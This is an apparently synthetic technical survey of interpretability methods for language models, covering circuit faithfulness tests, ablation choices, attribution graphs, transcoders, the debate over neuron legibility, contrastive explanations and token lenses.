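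The same example produces other odd results. A circuit of A and the +1 node fails the completeness test, which is supposed to detect missing parts, but the way to fix it is to remove a node. If the researcher counts the two useless nodes as one component, the minimality test correctly rejects it, so the result depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. Niels and Iván also point out that the completeness test forces a circuit to include every backup, which they think one can argue for or against. That seems right, since whether the backups matter depends on the reader. Someone who plans to delete part of the model needs to know about them, but someone who wants to know how the model produced "Mary" on this occasion does not.

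### The score depends on the ablation

To test a circuit, researchers have to remove the rest of the network, which they can do in many ways. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices, including whether to remove whole heads or only the connections between them, what to replace them with, and at which token positions to do this. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

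They then measured the Mary and John circuit again. The original 87% came from replacing whole heads with their average activations at particular positions. Removing connections instead of heads raised the score. Removing them at particular positions pushed the median well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because this test best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. Removing parts at every token position lowered the score. So did using activations from other prompts instead of averages, although for connections that difference could have been chance.

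A circuit's score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging across prompts. In an invented example, the full model has logit differences of 6 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4.8 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 3.15 out of 3.5, or 90%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 150%, which average to 115%. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first raised the real circuit's score substantially.

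The averages also hide large differences between prompts. On some prompts the recovered share was tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. The circuit matches the model on average partly because prompts where it overshoots offset prompts where it undershoots. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which the circuit's output differs most from the model's. They found that the circuit behaves differently from the model even on some ordinary prompts from the task it is supposed to explain.

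Different ablations remove different information, so not all of this variation is measurement error. Setting an activation to zero removes even the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with an average over similar prompts keeps that information, which the prompts share, and removes only the information about which name. A circuit based on zeros therefore has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while a circuit based on averages only has to include what determines which name. The first circuit roughly explains why the model output "Mary" rather than "the", and the second why it output "Mary" rather than "John".

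Miller and colleagues demonstrate this in a tiny network whose mechanism is known because it was compiled from a program, not trained. At each position, the network reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the network, but replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether the task includes working out positions. An earlier study had counted it as part of the correct circuit and concluded that three automatic search methods failed to recover that circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues matched the definition of the correct circuit to the ablation and applied all three methods to connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

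### Faster searches

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its heads, its MLPs, its input and its output, according to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Patching them one by one is slow, and larger models have far more. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates every effect at once from gradients, or slopes, which show how the loss (the measure of error) would respond to a tiny change in each activation:

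estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × slope of the loss

The estimate assumes that the slope of the loss is constant between the clean and corrupted activations. For example, a connection might have a clean activation of 4 and a corrupted activation of 0, with a loss that stays level as the activation falls from 4 to 2 and then rises by 3 as it falls from 2 to 0. Corrupting the connection would raise the loss by 3, but the slope at the clean value is zero, so the estimate is zero and the connection is left out of the circuit.

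Hanna and colleagues improved the method by averaging the slope over five points between the two activations, in a technique called EAP-IG. In the example, the five points are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The slope is −1.5 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so the average is −0.6. Multiplying by −4 gives an inexact estimate of 2.4, which is large enough to keep the connection.

They compared the methods on six tasks, looking for circuits that had 1–2% of the connections and recovered at least 85% of the performance. EAP-IG matched or beat the older method, sometimes by a wide margin. On prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet", where the verb has to agree with "keys", the older method's circuits recovered none of the performance until they had 1,000 connections. This was partly because the method had missed the connection from the input to the first MLP, and little else works without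 it. But on the Mary and John task, both fast methods levelled off at about 60%, while circuits based on actual patching soon passed 80%.

Before this comparison, researchers had often judged a fast method by how much its circuits overlapped with ones found by hand. By that standard the older method looked good. Hanna and colleagues argue that overlap is a poor substitute for testing faithfulness, since a circuit can contain nearly all the right parts and still lack one that the others depend on. They also compared circuits for different tasks. The circuits for naming a city's country and for naming the category a thing belongs to had an overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical parts. Relative to each task's own circuit, the category circuit recovered 61% of the performance on countries, but the country circuit recovered only 20% on categories.

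Comparisons like these are difficult when each study uses its own tasks and tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides a shared benchmark of four tasks and five models, which favours methods that recover causal pathways precisely and concisely. A shared benchmark makes scores comparable, but if Miller and colleagues are right, it must use a single version of each question to do so.

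### Several circuits for one behaviour

Sometimes several circuits fit equally well even after the researcher has chosen the question. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons each is small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. In one such network, trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, several sets of neurons each gave all four correct answers on their own. Many of these circuits were not contained in one another, and some had the same number of connections but a different layout, so choosing the smallest would not identify a single circuit.

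Testing the leading candidate circuits on new inputs did not single one out either. When the inputs contained random noise, all the candidates began to disagree with the network to a similar degree. Inputs far outside the usual range, such as 0 and 10, did not distinguish between the best two. In a version of the network trained with almost no noise, one circuit matched the network better on noisy inputs and another did so on out-of-range inputs. The toy case doesn't establish how common this ambiguity is in language models, but it is about as easy as the problem gets, since the network is tiny and its function is known exactly.

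### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLPs are large units that do many jobs. In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which use smaller units. The method first trains a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs with millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which only roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time.

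To explain a particular prompt, the researchers correct the copy so that it gives exactly the original output on that prompt. They add the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation as an error term, and they fix the attention weights and normalisation steps at their values from the original run. With those values fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a constant, so a computer can calculate all the effects and draw them as a graph. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and a few of the most probable output tokens.

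In Anthropic's best-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph has a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it does use the intermediate step.

The raw graphs are far too large to read. Pruning the nodes that contribute least to the output removes about nine-tenths of them, but also reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20%. Hundreds of nodes and many thousands of connections often still remain, so researchers combine similar features by hand to make a readable diagram. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in these cases the graphs captured only a small part of the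 mechanism.

Pruning is only one source of loss. The error terms are unexplained by definition. Because the method fixes the attention weights, the graph can trace information from one position to another but can't explain why a head attended to the source position. For the Mary and John prompt, this would leave out the central step, in which the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. The graph could still include the copying of "Mary" to the output.

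### Deep computations rewritten as shallow ones

The transcoder can also misrepresent the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports experiments on a toy model that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. Its outputs still matched the model's, but the graph no longer showed the steps the model had taken.

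As a simplified example, suppose a network first works out whether x and y are both true, and a later layer combines the result with z. A transcoder feature that reads the first layer has access to x, y and z, and can write directly to the later layer's output. The transcoder can therefore use a single feature that is active when all three are true, leaving out the intermediate result. In the Dallas case, a single feature would respond to "capital" and "Dallas" together and promote "Austin" directly, with no feature for Texas. Someone reading that graph would conclude that the model had memorised the answer.

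The usual training method encourages such rewriting. Researchers train transcoders with a sparsity penalty, which favors having few features active at once. A one-step account needs fewer active features, so the pressure to be brief is one cause of the unfaithfulness.

The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Some transcoders can write only to their own layer, so they cannot skip steps. For the same behaviour, they sometimes gave sharply different circuits from cross-layer transcoders. In those cases at least one of the two accounts must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Checks like the California experiment help, since that experiment would have failed if the Texas features had played no part in the answer.

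### Weight-sparse models

In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by training language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. They then pruned these models on narrow tasks, keeping only the nodes needed for good performance. The resulting circuits were readable, and smaller than those of ordinary models with the same performance.

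A replication mostly confirmed this. On two of its three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model at equal performance, and on the other task two of them did. But it also produced four lines of evidence that such circuits can be readable without being faithful:

- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. The model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which it had no reason to have learned. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.
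- An important attention pattern was missing. In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit the same head attends equally to every token, and the circuit works only because it keeps nodes that respond to names and almost nothing else.
- Some nodes had changed their roles. One node detects questions in the pruned circuit, but its activation at the end of a sentence in the full model doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question.
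- Many circuits failed on new prompts that the full model could handle. In "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so "match the earlier name" and "take the opposite of the later name" worked equally well. The full model was right on 81% of prompts with two men or two women, so it must mostly use the earlier name. Pruning often kept only the mechanism based on the later name, which gets those prompts wrong.

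The nonsense task seems the most troubling of these, because it means that a small, highly accurate circuit is weak evidence that the full model contained that mechanism. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit had to be three times as large as the one for the real task.

The model's last normalisation step, which rescales activations to a standard size, may partly explain this. In the full model, many nodes each contribute a little towards the right answer. The pruned model keeps only a few of them, and the normalisation step amplifies their contributions. When the scale was fixed at its original value, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy. Fixing the scale made the circuits generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so it is not a complete fix.

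These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. The replication also pruned more harshly than OpenAI did, setting removed activations to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas OpenAI used averages. The replication's author later thought that averages might have been more faithful, but the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" would then have had around 100 nodes.

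Another suggested remedy is to have the search remove random subsets of the unwanted nodes, or subsets that an adversary picks, instead of all of them at once. An algorithm that may remove thousands of nodes together can choose a set whose effects happen to cancel, like the +1 and −1 in the toy network. Testing subsets makes such cancellations much harder to exploit.

### The dispute over legible neurons

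Transcoders and sparse training are both based on the assumption that an ordinary network is too tangled to interpret directly. The evidence was that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image-recognition model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If so, the combinations are arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study how the network uses them.

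*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this was a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the startup Goodfire, had helped find some of the original examples, including a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there to recover later. Re-examination showed that nothing later in the network used that combination. The neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the essay.

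Cammarata attributes the apparent tangle to architecture and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The result held across a 300-fold range of model sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict.

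The evidence for language models is less complete. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used a different model and a different measure.

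Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the combination, but a reader who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not have predicted "do it yourself". A short label can therefore be true of a neuron and still be a poor guide to when it is active. The essay acknowledges that its percentages depend on thresholds for what counts as one job, and it presents its argument as a working hypothesis.

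Shone and Dunlap (2026) later found partial support for it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron's contribution is the same. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

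According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

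Potts's remark about evidence is weaker now than it was in October, because Goodfire published technical results in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with such results, because we could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

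That remaining problem seems large, given the number of neurons involved. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active neurons in each layer of a Qwen model and set the others to zero. When they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that were in use, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Even after this large reduction, a model with 40 layers would have 12,800 neurons left for a single token, and about 180,000 for a prompt as long as the Mary and John one. If 3% of those 180,000 were unexplained, the explanation would have more than 5,000 blank entries.

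Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold. If the trend continues, explanations that list active neurons will get longer as models improve, however readable each neuron is.

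The 2.9% is also an average over a particular set of texts. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a main reason for studying mechanisms was to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. An average can hide failures in those situations. Suppose the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, starts at 2. A rise of 2.9% could mean that the correct token becomes about 6% less probable everywhere, which would hardly matter. It could also mean that the correct token becomes about 300 times less probable in one case out of 100 and is unaffected in the rest.

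## Explaining one choice among tens of thousands of tokens

The circuit for the Mary and John prompts explains a choice between two names, but GPT-2 Small chooses among 50,257 tokens. Yin and Neubig (2022) argue in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that this makes language models harder to explain than text classifiers. A classifier may only have to separate good reviews from bad ones, while a language model has to decide the next word's part of speech, number, tense and meaning at once. An ordinary explanation mixes the evidence for all of these.

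### Counting the effects

If a network had only two possible outputs, its preference would be a single logit difference, and patching each of 144 heads would give 144 effects. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, but each target token has 50,256 foils, the other tokens the model could have chosen. Explaining one token by listing every head's effect on every logit difference between target and foil would take 144 × 50,256 = 7,236,864 numbers.

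Most of that list is redundant because the model computes all its logits from the same short list of numbers. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, write this last step as

logit of token w = x · U_w

Here x is the model's final state at the last position, which in GPT-2 Small consists of 768 numbers after normalisation. U_w is a fixed list of 768 numbers belonging to token w, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If patching a head changes x by Δx, the difference between the target t and a foil f changes by

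Δx · (U_t − U_f)

The 768 numbers in Δx therefore determine the head's effect on all 50,256 contrasts. For 144 heads, 144 × 768 = 110,592 numbers are enough, about 65 times fewer than the full list. The U lists contain another 38.6 million numbers, but they are part of the model and stay the same for every head and prompt. A larger vocabulary would not raise the limit of 110,592. It also would not require more patching, because each patched run produces all the logits at once.

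The shorter list is harder to read, though. An effect on "Mary" minus "John" has a clear meaning, but the individual numbers in Δx usually don't. If the reader has only a few foils in mind, listing the contrasts is also shorter, since five foils need only 720 numbers.

### What each output measure detects

Most patching experiments avoid long lists by reducing all the logits to one number, and the choice of number determines what the experiment measures. In an invented model with a vocabulary of three tokens, one head raises the logits of all names. The clean logits are 5 for "Mary", 3 for "John" and 4 for "the". When we overwrite the head's output with its output from a corrupted run, the logits become 3, 1 and 4.

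| Measure | Clean | Patched | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" minus "John" | 2 | 2 | Why "Mary" rather than "John"? |
| "Mary" minus "the" | 1 | −1 | Why "Mary" rather than "the"? |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.67 | 0.26 | Why "Mary" rather than anything else? |
| KL divergence from clean | 0 | 0.45 | How much did the whole output change? |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is a token's clean probability and p′ its patched probability, then

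KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / p′)

In the example, "Mary" contributes 0.63, "John" 0.08 and "the" −0.26, for a total of about 0.45 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

This head has no effect on the logit difference between the two names. Zhang and Nanda consider it an advantage that the metric leaves out such heads when the question is how the model chooses between names, and they recommend it for locating the parts of a network that matter. But the patch changed the model's most probable token from "Mary" to "the", and a researcher who looked only at the two names would miss this. The KL divergence reflects any change in the output probabilities, but a score of 0.45 does not show which tokens became more probable.

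Probability has a different weakness. It cannot fall below zero, so it can hide heads that work against the target. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the Mary and John prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", the probability of the original answer averaged only 0.03, and no patch could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. In this case, that required a drop of about 0.027. One of the two negative name movers lowered the probability by 0.022, so they missed it. With three random names in the corrupted prompt, the probability started at 0.0005 and they missed both. They detected both heads in each case when they used the logit difference.

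The measure can affect where a fact seems to be stored. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, a larger model, on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Someone using probability would be much more confident that the model retrieves the fact at the subject's last token.

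### Explanations with a named foil

Yin and Neubig apply the same idea to the words of the prompt. Their methods give each input token a score for its influence on the output, and they adapted three existing methods to include a foil. The simplest is erasure, which sets one input token to zero and measures how far the target's score falls. Let q(t) and q(f) be the model's scores for the target and the foil, and q₋ᵢ the same scores with input token i erased. Then

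ordinary erasure = q(t) − q₋ᵢ(t)

contrastive erasure = [q(t) − q₋ᵢ(t)] − [q(f) − q₋ᵢ(f)]

The other two methods use a gradient gᵢ, the slope of the model's score with respect to token i's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token). The contrastive versions replace the gradient of q(t) with the gradient of the difference:

gᵢ = gradient of q(t) − q(f) with respect to token i

gradient norm = sum of the absolute values of gᵢ

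gradient × input = gᵢ · (embedding of token i)

Erasure needs a new run of the model for every input token, whereas gradients give a cheaper estimate, as in edge attribution patching.

In Yin and Neubig's main example, the prompt is "Can you stop the dog from" and the model continues with "barking". Without a foil, gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", so it supports "crying" and "walking" as much as "barking". The explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking", since people more often want to stop something unpleasant.

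An example with invented numbers shows why this happens. Suppose that erasing "from" lowers the logits of both "barking" and "crying" by 6, while erasing "dog" lowers "barking" by 3 and "crying" by 0.5. Ordinary erasure ranks "from" above "dog", 6 to 3. Contrastive erasure subtracts the drop for "crying" from the drop for "barking", which gives "from" a score of 0 and "dog" a score of 2.5.

Yin and Neubig tested the methods on sentences where only one of two words is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the relevant evidence is "teenagers", because it rules out "herself". The ordinary explanations did not always rank such evidence higher than random scores would. The contrastive explanations usually did, and their advantage tended to be larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word.

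This test assumes that the model relies on the words that a grammarian would cite. Ferrando and colleagues left out two sets of sentences because many had the form "Many people have", in which the model could get the verb's number from either "many" or "people". They also found that different methods can still give different explanations when a foil is named. For a sentence in which the verb "has" depended on "report", none of the gradient and erasure methods highlighted "report", and their explanations differed from one another. A method that added up each input token's contribution to the logit difference, layer by layer, did highlight "report", and it generally matched the grammatical evidence better.

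### A small gain for readers

Yin and Neubig also tested whether naming a foil helps people predict a model. Ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 judgements about the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. For each judgement, a student saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, usually with an explanation, and chose the word they thought the model had preferred. The model preferred the correct word in exactly half of the sentences, so a student who always chose the correct word would score 50%.

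| Explanation | Accuracy | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input with foil | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure with foil | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Naming the foil raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for gradient × input and 1.5 for erasure. If the judgements were evenly divided among the five conditions, each condition had 800, and the gains amount to about 13 and 12 more correct answers. Yin and Neubig report that both gains are statistically significant in a model that allows for differences between students and word pairs, but gains this small would make little practical difference.

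Students did little better than a coin flip when the model had chosen the wrong word, even with the foil, and these are the cases where an explanation would be most valuable. Their opinion of the explanations also improved far more than their predictions did, with the share of erasure explanations they rated useful rising by 18 points. The ratings still carried some information. Students were right about 71% of the time when they found a contrastive erasure explanation useful and 54% of the time when they did not.

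The students in the experiment also received the foil, whereas someone reading a model's output has to think of one. Whichever foil they choose, the explanation will leave out other contrasts. For example, an explanation of why the model output "barking" rather than "crying" may not mention "stop", even though the model might have output "walking" without that word.

### Grouping thousands of foils

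One way to cover more contrasts is to group foils with similar explanations. Yin and Neubig took the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as targets and the 10,000 most frequent tokens as foils. For each target, they chose 500 sentences and computed a contrastive explanation for every foil in every sentence, for a total of 5 million explanations per target. They then joined each foil's 500 explanations into one list of numbers and used a clustering algorithm to group foils with similar lists.

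Many of the groups corresponded to recognisable distinctions. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". For "man", one group contained "fruit", "mouse", "ship", "acid" and "glass", which have little in common except that they are less likely than a man to invent or decide something. Grouping words by similar meaning would give different results, since the nearest neighbours of "fruit" in the model's embedding space are mostly other words for food, such as "tomato" and "berries".

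If this holds generally, a few statements such as "these words in the prompt call for a person rather than a thing" could replace thousands of separate contrasts, and they would be much less arbitrary than choosing one foil. But Yin and Neubig mainly illustrated the method with selected groups, and they did not test whether a group's shared explanation helps people predict the model. Some groups also have no obvious theme. For example, one group for the target "back" consists mostly of very common words such as "the", "to", "it" and "not".

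### Choosing outputs for an attribution graph

Attribution graphs, the diagrams of active features described in the previous section, leave out most of the vocabulary. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making them. By default, it traces the causes of the ten most probable next tokens, or of the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, whichever is fewer. If the top three tokens had probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.06, for example, the graph would have three output nodes. Users can change the number of tokens or trace a difference between logits, such as "Mary" minus "John".

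Including several outputs in a graph can clarify which contrast each part of the mechanism explains. In *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced these graphs, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". It answered "basketball" with 65% confidence. One path in the graph runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote basketball, football and other sports, which helps explain why the model named a sport at all. Another runs from "Michael Jordan" to features that promote basketball and suppress football, which explains why it named basketball rather than football. A graph based only on the difference between the two sports would understate the role of the first path.

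The size of such a graph depends on the length of the prompt rather than the size of the vocabulary. The replacement model has around a hundred active features at each position, so a 14-token prompt would produce about 1,400 feature nodes before pruning. The graph has at most ten output nodes, however many tokens are in the vocabulary.

The default rule works less well when the model spreads probability over many tokens. If the ten most probable tokens have a combined probability of 40%, the graph leaves out tokens that account for the other 60%. It will also nearly always omit a token with a probability of one in a thousand, even if a safety researcher cares about that token.

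### Reading activations as lists of tokens

With a lens, a researcher uses the vocabulary's tokens to label what is inside the model, rather than to explain why the model chose one of them. The logit lens, the oldest version, multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding matrix U as if it were the final state. This works near the end of the network but often gives nonsense earlier, where the model represents information differently.

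Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, each entry shows how much one number in the final state changes when one number in the intermediate activation changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, they calculate an average Jacobian:

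J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final state at the same or a later position t′. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. To read a particular activation h_ℓ, the lens computes

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix that contains the U lists for all tokens, norm is the model's own normalisation step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Sorting by probability gives a ranked list of words.

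The averaging matters because a single prompt would show only how the model uses the activation in that prompt. The average shows which words the activation tends to make more likely across many contexts, either immediately or later in the text. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's word lists were mostly uninterpretable.

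*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) examines why an average of slopes should work by relating the J-lens to the linear formula that predicts the later state with the smallest squared error. By Stein's lemma, the average slope matches the slope of this best linear formula when the inputs follow a normal distribution, but otherwise the two can differ. For the function x³, both slopes are 3 if x has a standard normal distribution. If x is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. The J-lens can therefore give a wrong estimate of an activation's effect when activations are far from normally distributed and the later layers are strongly non-linear.

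A large vocabulary also makes the readings ambiguous. The J-lens associates each token with a direction in activation space, and there are more tokens than dimensions, so the same activation can be written as many different combinations of tokens. With two dimensions and three tokens, for example, an activation in the direction of the third token could equally be a mixture of the first two. Gurnee and colleagues therefore look for combinations of only a few tokens, but they describe the limit as somewhat arbitrary.

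### Concepts longer than one token

A lens can list only single tokens from the vocabulary, and many concepts need more than one. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt asking for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first identify the object as a black hole. At layer 24, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth. A reader couldn't tell from this whether the activation represented a black hole, black coffee or just the colour.

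Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" would have the same average. Ranking every possible phrase is also impractical, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token sequences.

Gong and colleagues' method, Concept Lens, first proposes candidates by taking words from the J-lens list and prompting the model to complete each one into a concept, with the original prompt as context. To score each candidate, it puts the concept into a fixed prompt containing an instruction to remember it, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris, and records the activations during that sentence. It then subtracts what is common to all concepts and compares the direction of the result with the direction of the activation to be explained. It ranks the candidates together with single tokens.

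The scoring was tested on 500 single-token words. Each was split in two ("airport" became "air" and "port"), and the goal was to recover the original word's direction. Concept Lens matched the right word 98.0–99.8% of the time, while averaging the directions of the two pieces succeeded at most 66.8% of the time.

The main test used 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts on each of five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt referred to a concept only indirectly. On average across the models, Concept Lens ranked the right concept in the top ten for 36.6% of the prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, a variant that gives better readings in early layers. An existing method with a fixed list of 38,400 concepts did so for 21.7%, largely because only about a quarter of the right answers were on its list.

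The main difficulty was finding the right candidate. When the researchers themselves added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of the prompts, depending on the model and the lens. All these figures are somewhat generous, because a concept counted if it reached the top ten at just one of the middle layers. But some apparent failures may be correct readings. For a prompt about event horizons, the expected concept is a black hole, but the model might reach the answer without it.

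A concept can also rank highly because the prompt suggests it, even if the model doesn't use it. Gong and colleagues tested whether the model used a concept by replacing the activation's component for that concept with the component for another and checking whether the answer changed to match. The answer matching the new concept entered the model's top ten in 27.6–60.9% of trials, compared with 1.7–4.8% for random directions. So the directions often have the expected causal effect, but in many trials the new answer didn't reach the top ten.

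In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one of which contained a contradiction. The top concept in the reading was "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory version and "youngest person" for the consistent one. The answers alone would give no reason to think the model had processed the puzzles differently.

### Explaining a whole reply

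Most people who want an explanation are asking about a whole reply. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, so nobody could list the foils. One could explain each token separately, but the reader would then have to combine 20 explanations.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, reduce the reply to a single score instead. Their framework, MExGen, removes parts of the input, runs the model again and measures how much the reply changes. It has two main ways of doing so. If the model's probabilities are available, it can compute how likely the original reply is, given the altered input x:

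score = (1/n) × sum over t of log P(token t | earlier tokens of the reply, x)

Here n is the number of tokens in the reply. If only text is available, MExGen has the model write a new reply and uses another language model to rate how similar it is to the original. In the simplest version, the importance of a part of the input is the score with the full input minus the score without that part. To limit the number of runs, MExGen starts with large units such as sentences and divides only the most important ones into phrases or words.

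Suppose a model is given a short biography of Beyoncé and asked where she was born, and it replies "She was born and raised in Houston". Removing everything after the biography's first sentence makes the model reply that the answer is not in the text. That reply has almost nothing in common with the original, so the removed part must be important. Removing only "and raised" from the biography changes the reply less, to "She was born in Houston".

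As with patching, the choice of score changes the explanation. The probability score measures whether the model would still write the same words, and the similarity scores measure whether it would write something similar in meaning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the importance rankings that different scores produced on a summarisation task. The rankings from the similarity scores agreed fairly well with one another (rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings) but less well with the ranking from the probability score (0.43 to 0.58).

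The probability score is also biased because it takes the earlier tokens of the reply as given. If the reply is "Houston, Texas", then "Texas" will be likely after "Houston" even when the biography is missing. Nearly all the measured effect will come from "Houston", although the model needed the biography for both words.

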